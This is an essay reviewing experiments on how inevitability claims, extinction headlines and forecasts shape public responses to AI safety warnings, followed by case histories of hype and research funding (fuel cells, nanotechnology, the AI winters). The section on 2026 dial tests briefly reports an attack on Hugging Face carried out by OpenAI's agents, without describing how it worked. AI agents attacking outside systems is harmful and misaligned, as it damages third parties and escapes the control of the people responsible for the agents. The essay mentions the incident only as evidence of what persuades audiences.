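No one appears to have published an experiment in which researchers told randomly chosen people that AI is inevitable and then measured their response to a safety warning. But psychologists have told people that an election result, a tuition rise or a new law was likely or certain, and measured how much they minded. Other researchers have varied what people read about AI, including how dangerous it is and when it will arrive.

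### Liking what seems likely

*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports a survey of 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University in the week before the US presidential election of November 2000. Each questionnaire began with a forecast, supposedly from experts who had predicted the last four presidential elections to within one percentage point. The forecast had five versions, ranging from a 51 to 43 per cent win for Al Gore to a win by the same margin for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be on a nine-point scale.

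Republicans liked Bush more when the forecast favoured him, and Gore more when it favoured Gore. Democrats liked Gore less as his chances fell and seemed to like Bush more as his chances rose, though the result for Bush could have been due to chance (p = 0.07, where p is the probability of a result at least this strong if the forecast made no difference). People who supported neither party showed no such pattern.

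A forecast also tells people which candidate is popular, so they may just have been agreeing with the majority. To rule this out, the researchers told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a change in tuition fees. Each student read about either a rise or a cut, which was either very large or small. The students minded a large rise less when it was more likely, and they found a large cut less attractive when it was less likely. Likelihood made no difference to how they felt about a small change.

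This is rationalization, and in both studies only people with something at stake did it.

### Certain and nearly certain restrictions

Psychologists have also found the opposite response, called reactance. In a 1966 experiment, people rated a record as much more desirable after learning that they couldn't choose it as a gift.

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people's response to a restriction depends on whether it is certain. They had 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing more. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third group read instead that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would.

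Compared with the control group, students who thought the law was certain liked lower speed limits more (p = 0.04), and students who thought it was merely likely seemed to like them less (p = 0.06). Both effects appeared only among people who drove often in the city, with standardised coefficients of 0.41 for the certain law and −0.40 for the likely one.

The second study tested how 258 American adults reacted to a ban on using mobile phones while driving. Some read that the ban was certain, some that there was a "quite small" chance officials would vote it down, and some that there was a reasonable chance of this. A control group read about no ban. For half of the participants, the story was set in India. Those who read that a ban was certain in the US said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them than the control group did. Those who read that a US ban was only likely said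 it mattered more, whether the chance of it being voted down was small or reasonable. A ban in India had neither effect. People therefore don't seem to have reasoned that a law nobody opposes must be a good one, since that would apply equally to an Indian law.

Kay's and Laurin's results are hard to reconcile when an outcome is likely but not certain. In Kay's study, students minded an 80 per cent chance of a large tuition rise less than a 20 per cent chance. But in Laurin's, a very likely phone ban provoked as much resistance as a fairly likely one, and more than no ban. Kay's study had no group that read nothing about tuition, so the 80 per cent chance might still have annoyed students more than reading nothing would have. This gap matters for AI because most of what people hear about its future is likely but not certain.

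The samples in Laurin's studies were also small. With n people in each of two groups, a study has a good chance (80 per cent) of detecting a difference only if it is at least about

2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

The speed-limit study had about 25 people per group, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The phone study had about 32 per group, which lowers that threshold to 0.7. Both would be very large effects for a paragraph of text to produce. When small studies report significant results, the true effects often turn out to be smaller, and direct replications of these two studies are hard to find. Kay's hypothesis also draws partly on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done. Several laboratories working together recently failed to reproduce one of that theory's standard experiments.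 This is a reason for some caution about both Kay's and Laurin's findings, although the project was not designed to test them and Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When replication fails*, stress that the result doesn't refute the theory.

*Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) later reported experiments in which people reacted favourably to restrictive policies if nobody drew their attention to the restriction, or if somebody did but they were too mentally busy to think about it. This suggests that reactance takes some attention and effort, which many people may not give to news about AI.

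### Once the change has happened

Kristin Laurin's later paper *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies of what happens when something people expect becomes real. In the first, she surveyed San Francisco residents through Facebook about a ban on selling plastic water bottles. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, she reached 29 people the day before the ban took effect and 50 the following week, and the later group viewed it more favourably. The two groups were different people, so they may have disagreed from the start.

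In her second study, she avoided this problem by surveying the same people twice. She asked 248 smokers in Ontario how much of their smoking they did in parks and on restaurant patios, where a new law was about to prohibit it. Those she surveyed again after the law took effect reported having done less of their smoking in those places than they had first said. Those she surveyed again just before it took effect gave much the same answer as they had the first time. The law seems to have led people to play down its effect on them.

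In the third study, Laurin surveyed Americans twice before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 and once in the three days after it. Their attitudes to his presidency improved after he took office, even among those who had wanted someone else and those who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* quotes her conclusion that polls about a new policy will "overestimate how much opposition will actually emerge" once it is in force.

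### What this predicts for AI

If these findings carry over to AI, an inevitability claim could weaken a warning even when it doesn't make restraint seem futile. It could lead listeners to rationalize the technology and so mind the danger less, whereas someone who only thinks restraint is futile still minds it. Kay's results also imply that telling people a pause will never happen could make them want one less, just as students found a tuition cut less attractive when it seemed unlikely.

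Laurin's 2012 results imply that a small change in wording could reverse how people react to claims that superintelligence is coming. People told "Superintelligence is coming whatever we do" should become reconciled to it if they believe the claim, while people told "Superintelligence is very likely, unless governments stop it" should resent it more than if they had heard nothing. A promoter who only half convinces the public that superintelligence is inevitable could therefore provoke the opposition he wanted to avoid. In practice, people hear both kinds of claim, often in the same week, and few can be as sure about superintelligence as about a law that has already passed.

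Laurin and her colleagues also thought that people who had accepted a regime as permanent might turn against it after seeing similar regimes fall. They had the Arab uprisings of 2011 in mind. By the same reasoning, hearing how Congress dropped the supersonic airliner might make someone less resigned to AI, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The same psychology applies to restrictions on AI. A proposed pause might take away some freedom from people who use AI every day, so they will probably resist it while Congress is still debating it. If it became law, many of them would presumably come to object to it less, as Ontario's smokers did.

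The 2018 studies suggest that people accept a technology more readily once it arrives than when they are only told it is coming. If so, polls in which majorities want superhuman AI held back may overstate how many people would object once it existed. So far, though, concern about the pace of AI has remained high as chatbot use has spread.

There are two good reasons to doubt that rationalization explains much about how people receive AI safety warnings. First, rationalization seems to require that people care about the outcome, and many don't care much about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that people surveyed in five countries rank AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Most of the public may resemble the voters of 2000 who supported neither party. Second, Laurin and her colleagues acknowledged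 that some restrictions may be too abhorrent to rationalize even when they are certain. Their example was a government announcing that it would arrange all marriages, and human extinction is surely worse than that.

### Headlines about extinction

The largest experiments on AI risk concern warnings and don't vary how inevitable AI seems. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction hypothesis on 10,800 people in three studies between February and June 2024. The first study included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They preregistered their hypotheses.

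Three groups of participants read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI threatening humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

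The extinction headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The third study also found an increase of 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. These increases were small, and people in every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

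The only evidence that the extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms came from the second study, where the headlines lowered the expected impact of those harms by 0.42 points out of ten. This result narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051), and in the larger third study the expected impact rose by 0.11 points instead. In the first study, the extinction headlines made people think AI was slightly more capable of immediate harm.

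A failure to find an effect can simply mean that a study was too small, but this one was large enough to exclude much distraction. In the third study, the extinction headlines changed AI's perceived capability for immediate harm by 0.14 points out of ten, with p = 0.27. Those two figures imply a standard error of about 0.13 and a 95 per cent confidence interval of

0.14 ± 0.25, or roughly −0.11 to 0.39

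The same calculation for likelihood and impact gives lower limits of about −0.2. The headlines therefore probably reduced concern about present harms by no more than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, if at all.

These results come from members of the public who had just read five headlines, and years of such coverage might have a different effect.

### Being told when AI will arrive

Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University came closer to testing the effect of inevitability claims by varying a forecast of when AI could replace workers. They surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three randomly chosen groups each read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineering to nursing, by 2026, 2030 or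 2060. A fourth group read no forecast.

People who read one of the forecasts worried slightly more about losing work to machines, but their support for retraining, a universal basic income and other policies hardly changed. The university's article gives no effect sizes and is inconsistent about which dates increased worry. It says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but also that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggested that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a date two years away.

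With about 610 people in each group, the study could reliably detect a difference of around 0.16 standard deviations, so it probably didn't miss a large effect. This counts against any theory that a single confident forecast changes what people want from government. Menon and Zhang described people's expectations about automation as stubborn, and people who have heard about AI for years have little reason to revise their opinions after reading one more paragraph about it.

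However, respondents didn't read that intervention would be useless, so the forecasts weren't inevitability claims. The forecasts also combined the claim that AI would arrive with the claim that it would transform work, so the experiment couldn't separate the effects of the two claims. The policies included limits on automation, but those restrict how employers use AI, not how fast companies develop it. An experiment on support for a pause in AI development might have had different results.

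### Promises and the demand for regulation

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested whether good news about AI makes people less keen to regulate it. The researchers randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI saves energy, to read that it consumes as much energy as whole countries, or to read nothing. The message came from either a scientist or a journalist. Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100.

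| Outcome | Control group's average | Effect of good news | Effect of bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI helps the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for environmental regulation of AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |

According to the abstract, positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the evidence for this is weak. The 4.2-point drop had a p-value of 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05 even on a one-sided test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction. The increase in support after bad news was significant on that test (p = 0.027), but would narrowly miss the threshold on the more common two-sided test.

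The effect sizes are more informative than the significance tests. Good news changed beliefs by 20 points but support for regulation by only about 4, and after either message people still clearly favoured regulation. So even a promise that people believe may do little to weaken their wish for rules. The good news helped the industry more in another way, raising support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points. People who read about AI's energy use became 10.5 points more pessimistic about its effect on humanity in general, while those who read the good news didn't become significantly more optimistic.

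The experiment was about energy use, and none of its participants read that AI might escape human control. The promise was also modest compared with curing most diseases within ten years.

Legislators may respond differently from the public. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed about 7,300 American state legislators about AI policy and tracked whether their offices clicked on the links. Some emails told a story and others offered expert information. The stories drew about as many clicks as the expert information. This suggests that someone who wants a legislator's attention doesn't need technical evidence, which helps people who warn about AI as much as those who promote it. But a click only shows interest, and a legislator who is interested in a warning can still vote against acting on it.

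### Which warnings move people to act

Campaigners have tested warnings against each other to find out which would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want stronger AI policy, including the Seismic Foundation. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of the six.

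Their explanation is that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The test can't show which of these is right, or whether people just didn't believe the messages.

This method ranks messages but doesn't measure how persuasive they are. Suppose a message about jobs made 12 per cent more people willing to sign a petition, one about children 11 per cent more, and one about extinction 10 per cent more. The extinction message could lose almost every comparison and still be nearly as useful as the others. When a theme has only three messages, the wording of one can also affect the theme's average. The average for mental health fell considerably because of one odd line, in which the speaker said AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real.

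A randomised trial supports the same conclusion, however. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the trial, which the Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about various harms from AI, then reported how willing they were to act. Extinction mobilised them least, scoring 14 out of 100. The post adds that PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026.

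Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction made people slightly more worried about extinction, so it seems that people can accept such a warning without wanting to act on it. This is evidence against the idea that higher stakes automatically make people more receptive to a warning. However, none of these experiments varied whether people thought AI could be stopped, and people who accept a danger may do nothing about it because they think acting would be futile.

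### Before and after Hugging Face

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested scripts about AI on groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each line. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) doesn't name a client or give the number of participants.

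The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, the firm replaced the three executives' warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", and says that participants stopped treating warnings of future dangers as scaremongering.

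The focus groups are weak evidence that a real incident persuades people better than a businessman's prediction, although this is plausible, especially for people who suspect that the prediction is hype. Different people may have taken part in the two rounds, and nobody assigned them to a script at random. The firm also replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing, and it admitted that the risks sound like science fiction. The improvement could have come from either of these changes, from removing the executives, or from adding the attack.

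It is also unclear how much the speaker matters. Brodeur and colleagues found that it made almost no difference whether the speaker was a scientist or a journalist, but neither has a product to sell. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports a poll in which American voters agreed most with a statement by Pope Leo XIV, that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment", and least with one by Marc Andreessen. The statements differed as much as the speakers did, so the poll doesn't show whether voters were responding to the pope or to what he said.

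Two smaller findings from the focus groups are more directly relevant to inevitability. Participants in the first round supported all six policies on offer, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Some conservative men raised the race argument themselves, objecting that nothing would make China restrain itself if the United States did, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. They apparently saw the race argument as a reason to include China rather than to give up on restraint, though there were too few of them to show how common this view is.

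Participants also heard an optimistic script but didn't believe many of its claims about miraculous improvements in health, food production and the economy. If listeners don't believe promises this large, the promises may weaken the case for caution less than the speakers hope.

### An experiment on inevitability itself

Researchers have studied related questions but have not tested how claims of inevitability affect beliefs about AI risk. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, lists an experimental study of how people perceive technological determinism in science fiction films and writing about AI. Judging by its title, that study is about whether people notice determinism, not whether it changes their response to a warning.

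A direct test would need at least four groups. One would read that AI will become superhuman whatever governments do, another would read a safety warning, a third would read both, and a fourth would read neither. The effect of the claim on the reception of the warning is then

(both − claim only) − (warning only − neither)

The subtraction is necessary because an inevitability claim may change people's views about AI even without a warning. Comparing only the people who read both texts with those who read the warning alone would mix this effect with the claim's effect on how people respond to the warning.

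To separate rationalization from reactance, the experiment would need another version of the claim in which superhuman AI is very likely but governments could still prevent it. It would also have to vary the claim that AI will transform society separately, since that claim could push people in a different direction. It should measure several outcomes, because the possible mechanisms predict different patterns across them.

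| If the claim causes | Belief in the danger | Liking for AI | Support for a pause | Support for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futility | Same | Same | Lower | Same or higher |
| Rationalization | Probably lower | Higher | Lower | Probably lower |
| Reactance | Same or higher | Lower | Higher | Probably higher |
| Distrust of the warning | Lower | Same | Lower | Lower |

An experiment that asked only about a pause could not show whether people thought a pause would be futile or had come to like what they expected (rationalization). Campaigners could answer the first view with evidence that restraint works, but that might not be enough to persuade people who are rationalizing.

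The sample would have to be large. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations with the subtraction above, researchers need about

(2.8 × 2 / 0.1)² ≈ 3,100 people per group

or roughly 12,500 people in all. An effect twice as large would need only a quarter as many. The larger number is feasible. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) recruited 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for an experiment on why AI has not become a polarizing political issue.

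A harder problem is getting people to believe the text. After reading it, participants should say whether they think superhuman AI would arrive even if governments tried to stop it. If the claim doesn't change their answers to that question, a finding of no effect on support for a pause means very little. If it does, researchers can estimate the effect of the belief itself. Suppose that the text persuades an extra 10 per cent of readers that AI is unstoppable and lowers support for a pause by 2 percentage points. Then the people it persuaded became about

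2 / 10 = 20 percentage points

less likely to support a pause. These figures are invented, and the calculation works only if the text has no other effect on support, such as making readers distrust whoever wrote it.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compares people's views before and after they read about AI. As a useful precaution against a misleading null result, one group reads material explicitly about AI's risks, which earlier work suggests can change people's minds. If even that group's views don't change, the experiment probably can't detect anything. It would also help to test the wording first, as the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) did with interviews and a pilot survey. Some readers may take "inevitable" to mean only "very likely", and Laurin's work suggests that this difference could reverse the result.

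One reading session is a poor substitute for hearing for years that AI can't be stopped. Researchers could send the same people short articles every week for several months and question them again some weeks after the last article. They could also study legislators, as Schiff and Schiff did. They could email every legislator the same safety briefing, tell a random half in the email that AI can't be stopped, and compare how many in each half open the briefing.

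## Studies of whether hype moves funding and research agendas

A warning can change people's opinions without leading anyone to fund the work it calls for, so budgets, grants and publications are a stricter measure of its reception than a questionnaire. If inflated expectations draw money to a technology, the people who study its dangers might get less, or they might get more because a large programme can afford a safety budget. Most research on where the money goes is about technologies other than AI.

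### Fuel cells after the headlines

A stationary fuel cell makes electricity and heat for a building, usually from hydrogen or natural gas. In 2001 the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, a German daily, printed 120 articles about fuel cells, compared with 170 about the death of Princess Diana in 1997.

Konrad and Ruef (2007), in *Hopes, Hypes & Disappointments*, compared press coverage of fuel cells in German-speaking Europe between 1993 and 2006 with company projects, conferences and public funding. After 2001 newspapers lost interest and people expected the technology to reach the market later, but work on it continued. Vaillant, a boiler maker, put 56 units into field tests, and Sulzer Hexis, which had installed more than 100 early units, developed a new model. However, a Bosch consortium dissolved, and Siemens gave up a power plant project in 2002 because nobody sold a small enough gas turbine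 to go with the fuel cell, a problem unrelated to press coverage.

Konrad and Ruef offer two explanations for why the work continued. First, people lowered their hopes for fuel cells but still wanted the benefits they had expected from them, such as a cleaner and more secure energy supply. Second, the associations, committees and public research programmes they had set up during the excitement carried on afterwards. From 2003 the European Union assigned €2.8 billion to two hydrogen projects for 2005 to 2015, although the press had already lost interest.

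Konrad and Ruef list reasons for firms to go along with a shared expectation, including the technology's promise, the firm's image, and adapting to the "inevitable". This is a rare mention of inevitability in research on funding. But their findings were preliminary, and they didn't report how many firms reasoned this way.

Later studies suggest that disappointment affected fuel cell work more than it had seemed to. Konrad, Markard and colleagues (2012), in *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment*, found that the pace and direction of the work changed. Organisations' reactions depended on how the technology fitted their strategy and how much they relied on outside approval. Bakker and Budde, in *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes*, report that after a decade of hype, hydrogen researchers struggled to raise money, especially from private investors, and felt that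 their own overpromising had hurt them. *Technological hype and disappointment* (2012) adds that disappointment mostly hurt those parts of the field where high expectations had not led to stable institutions and long-term commitments.

If the same holds for warnings, a few months of public alarm will matter mainly if somebody uses that time to set up a funded organisation.

### Gartner's curve

The best-known model of hype is a curve that the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995. Expectations rise sharply after a trigger to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb slowly to a plateau where the technology is useful. According to Gartner, the vertical axis measures expectations and the horizontal axis relates them to the technology's proven value over time.

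Technologies don't reliably follow this curve, so it gives funders little reason to treat disappointment as a stage to wait out, and gives people little reason to dismiss a warning about AI because a trough is due. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and found inconsistencies. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* extended earlier work by the investor Michael Mullany and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through despondency to widespread use. Many others spread without this swing from excitement to despondency.

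By contrast, a 2020 analysis by Kaivo-Oja found that most of the 151 technologies it covered went through all five stages, according to *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025). The results may differ this much because there is no agreed measure of expectations. Some researchers count newspaper articles, others count patents or web searches, and Gartner's analysts use their judgement to place technologies on a curve they have already drawn. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Economist that this was "vibe-based data". Shi and Herniman complain in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (2023) that academic research has done little more than confirm that hypes occur, without explaining why they rise and fall.

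The fit is poor partly because technologies differ. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors and concluded that hype patterns "vary a lot". A field's ability to survive disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels interacted, which is close to what Konrad and Ruef found for fuel cells.

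The incentive to exaggerate also varies between technologies. *On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (2015), which compares hybrid and hydrogen cars, reports that companies have a strong incentive to raise expectations when a technology depends on new infrastructure. Hybrid cars can use ordinary petrol stations, but hydrogen cars need new stations that nobody will build without expecting hydrogen cars. *Tentative governing of fuel cell innovation in a dynamic network of expectations* (2019) reports that enthusiasm for battery cars later forced the people steering fuel-cell research to adapt. A curve that tracks only one technology leaves out this influence from competitors.

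Generative AI hasn't followed the curve either. Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* reports that press attention rose and fell while venture capitalists kept investing more. So there is little evidence that interest in AI, and with it the need for caution, will fade on a predictable schedule.

### How nanotechnology got its money

Nanotechnology is the study and control of matter at about 1 to 100 nanometres, where materials can have unusual properties. President Clinton launched the US National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, partly to make the country more competitive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology* (2012).

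Fisher and Mahajan (2006) report in *Contradictory intent?* that the National Science Foundation expected nanotechnology to have an economic impact of over $1 trillion by 2015. Ray Kurzweil told Congress that nanotechnology would help people overcome pollution, poverty, disease and ageing in the 2020s. Other witnesses presented nanotechnology as a race between countries. Alan Marty, an adviser to an industry group, said foreign competitors were outpacing the United States in several areas. Christine Peterson, who ran the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, said that not developing the technology would "amount to unilateral disarmament".

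Federal spending on nanotechnology rose from $116 million in 1997 to $270 million in 2000 and $960 million in 2004. Some of this growth may have been existing work relabeled as nanotechnology. Fisher and Mahajan quote a science writer who said that people who used to call themselves materials scientists or organic chemists had become nanotechnologists, and they suggest that people did this partly to get funding. Counts of grants or papers in any fashionable field, including AI, have the same problem.

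The warnings were just as large. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote that self-replicating nanoscale robots might outcompete people for natural resources, a scenario known as "grey goo". Michael Crichton wrote a bestselling novel, *Prey*, about runaway nanotechnology. Environmental groups asked whether the new materials would be the next asbestos, and Prince Charles called for precaution.

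Officials remembered what public opposition had done to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The National Research Council had warned in 2002 that ignoring people's concerns could intensify them. Six days after the president signed the programme into law, Philip Bond of the Department of Commerce said that addressing legitimate ethical and societal issues early was necessary "as a business proposition".

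In the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), the US Congress told the president to ensure American leadership in nanotechnology and to speed its use by industry. The same list of duties included research on ethical, legal and environmental concerns, including the use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Research centres had to include such work, and officials had to hold public discussions, for example through citizens' panels. Congress also ordered a study of whether self-replicating machines needed standards or safeguards.

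Fisher and Mahajan saw an unresolved tension between speeding up the technology and letting society's concerns influence it. But they also thought the law could be a radical change in science policy, because it asked for research on those concerns to be done alongside the technical work "insofar as possible", rather than after it.

This is the best example of large claims about a technology making room for caution. Bond's reasoning suggests that, with a trillion dollars supposedly at stake, officials only had to fear that the public might believe in grey goo, whether or not they believed in it themselves. Research on society's concerns was an inexpensive way to guard against that risk. The arrangement also lasted. The law's spending authorisations ended in 2008, as the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* notes, but the amended text of the Act (2023) still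 contained the clauses on societal research.

### How much of it went to safety

The Act authorised about $3.68 billion for five agencies from 2005 to 2008. The Environmental Protection Agency's share was $24.8 million, or 0.7 per cent, though other agencies also funded safety research. For 2006 the agencies reported spending $37.7 million on environmental, health and safety research, about 3 per cent of the initiative's research money. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed the projects and judged that about a fifth of this sum went to work that wasn't mainly about risk, which lowers the share to a little over 2 per cent.

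Agencies said they had spent $38.5 million on risk research in 2005, but Andrew Maynard, a physicist who had worked on the safety of nanomaterials for the government, could find only $11 million of highly relevant work, less than 1 per cent of the initiative's budget. By 2010 the official share had risen to nearly 5 per cent. For comparison, the Human Genome Project set aside 3 to 5 per cent of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions.

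So the law provided for caution, and a small part of the money went to it. Eric Drexler, the engineer who made nanotechnology famous in the 1980s, had predicted machines that could build almost anything and warned that they might copy themselves out of control. In December 2003, the month the Act became law, he debated the idea in print with Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist who had campaigned for the federal programme. Smalley argued that such machines were impossible and complained that Drexler and his supporters had "scared our children". The programme's leaders went on promising a second industrial revolution while dismissing the danger Drexler had described.

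Smalley may well have been right about the chemistry, but the episode shows that people can accept a promoter's promises while rejecting a warning from the same source.

### Nordmann's objection to speculative ethics

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought that ethicists had taken the grand claims too seriously. In "If and Then" (2007), he described a common mistake in their arguments. A writer begins with a condition, such as "if people could one day stop ageing", and discusses what would follow. A few pages later, the writer has dropped the condition and readers are debating immortality as though it were imminent, so anyone who doubts the premise seems to be avoiding a moral duty.

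Nordmann considered ethical concern a scarce resource, and he didn't want people to waste it on implausible futures while real developments needed attention. The history of nanotechnology gives his view some support, because a mundane worry proved better founded than a dramatic one. Grey goo never appeared, but in 2008 toxicologists reported that injecting long carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice caused inflammation like that from asbestos.

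The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the focus on speculation was misplaced. She argued that if ethicists discussed only what was current or likely, they would have to give up some of their most important projects, and scientists would get no guidance about which futures to aim for. Like Price, she thought that the things that matter most, and so deserve people's concern, could include improbable developments.

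Nordmann's point about the missing "if" is a good test for any warning, including those about AI. His point about scarcity needs evidence, and the 2003 Act is weak evidence against it, since Congress put superhuman AI and ordinary environmental harm in the same clause and asked for research on both. Fears of grey goo may have helped toxicologists get their grants, but nobody has shown this, and the comparison with asbestos might have been enough on its own.

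### The AI winters

In the 1970s, AI researchers lost much of their funding when they failed to meet the expectations they had raised. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, to review the field, and published his report in 1973. He concluded that no part of AI had yet had the major impact its researchers had promised. One problem he stressed was combinatorial explosion. A program that has to consider 10 options at each step faces

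10^3 = 1,000 possibilities after three steps, and 10^10 = 10 billion after ten

so methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones. The council cut its support, and serious AI research survived at only a few British universities. In the United States, defence officials who wanted practical results also reduced their spending.

Funding returned in the early 1980s. Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, had begun to sell, and Japan had announced a national project to build intelligent "fifth generation" computers. Britain and the United States each responded with a large programme. By the end of the decade expert systems had disappointed their buyers, and American funders cut back again.

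These episodes show that a field can lose its funding when it disappoints people, at least when its results really are poor. They don't show how disappointment affects funding for safety research, because there was hardly any to cut. I. J. Good, a British statistician, had warned in 1965 that people might need to control a machine cleverer than themselves, but no agency had a budget for the problem.

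### Has AI research narrowed?

Hype may change what researchers study as well as how much money they have. In "A narrowing of AI research?" (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos measured the variety of topics in AI papers. One standard measure of variety, Rao-Stirling diversity, adds up every pair of topics:

diversity = Σ (share of topic i × share of topic j × distance between them)

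Diversity is high when researchers spread their work evenly over very different topics. It can fall even when every topic in a field grows. Suppose a field has two topics at distance 1, with 50 papers on each. Counting the pair in both orders, its diversity is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the field grows to 900 papers on one topic and 100 on the other, its diversity falls to 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

Klinger and his colleagues found that the diversity of AI research had stopped increasing. Papers with company authors were less varied and more influential than academic ones. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning, which needs a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods, on health, and on AI's ethical and social implications.

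Since then companies have become more dominant. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry built 96 per cent of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11 per cent in 2010. About 70 per cent of new American PhDs in AI took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21 per cent in 2004. In 2024 Ahmed and other colleagues found that most AI companies published little or nothing on the ethical, social and legal side of AI.

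But hype is only one possible cause. Researchers moved to deep learning after 2012 because it beat other methods at recognising images, and later at translation and much else. A few of the leading companies also publish a good deal of technical safety research, so company influence doesn't reduce every kind of caution. A company may find it easier to fund work on controlling its models than work on whether anyone should use them.

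### Safety's share of AI research

The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University counted about 30,000 papers on AI safety published from 2017 to 2022. The annual number roughly quadrupled over that period, but these papers made up about 2 per cent of all AI research. That is close to safety's share of nanotechnology research in 2006, although the nanotechnology share was measured in dollars rather than papers. The count includes work on making ordinary systems more reliable, so papers on losing control of advanced AI were a much smaller fraction. It also ends before the surge of public warnings in 2023.

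Spending is harder to measure. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder of AI safety research, offered about $40 million for technical projects over the following five months. Private investors had put about $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index, roughly 2,700 times as much. The comparison gives an idea of scale but not safety's share of spending, because it leaves out other funders and the companies' own safety teams, and the $109 billion also pays for chips, salaries and advertising.

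Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, and their promises are a poor guide to it. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superhuman AI. Less than a year later it dissolved the team responsible. People familiar with the team's work told *Fortune* that it had never received anything close to that amount. The public warnings of 2023 had led to a commitment that no one outside the company could enforce.

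### What became of the AI safety institutes

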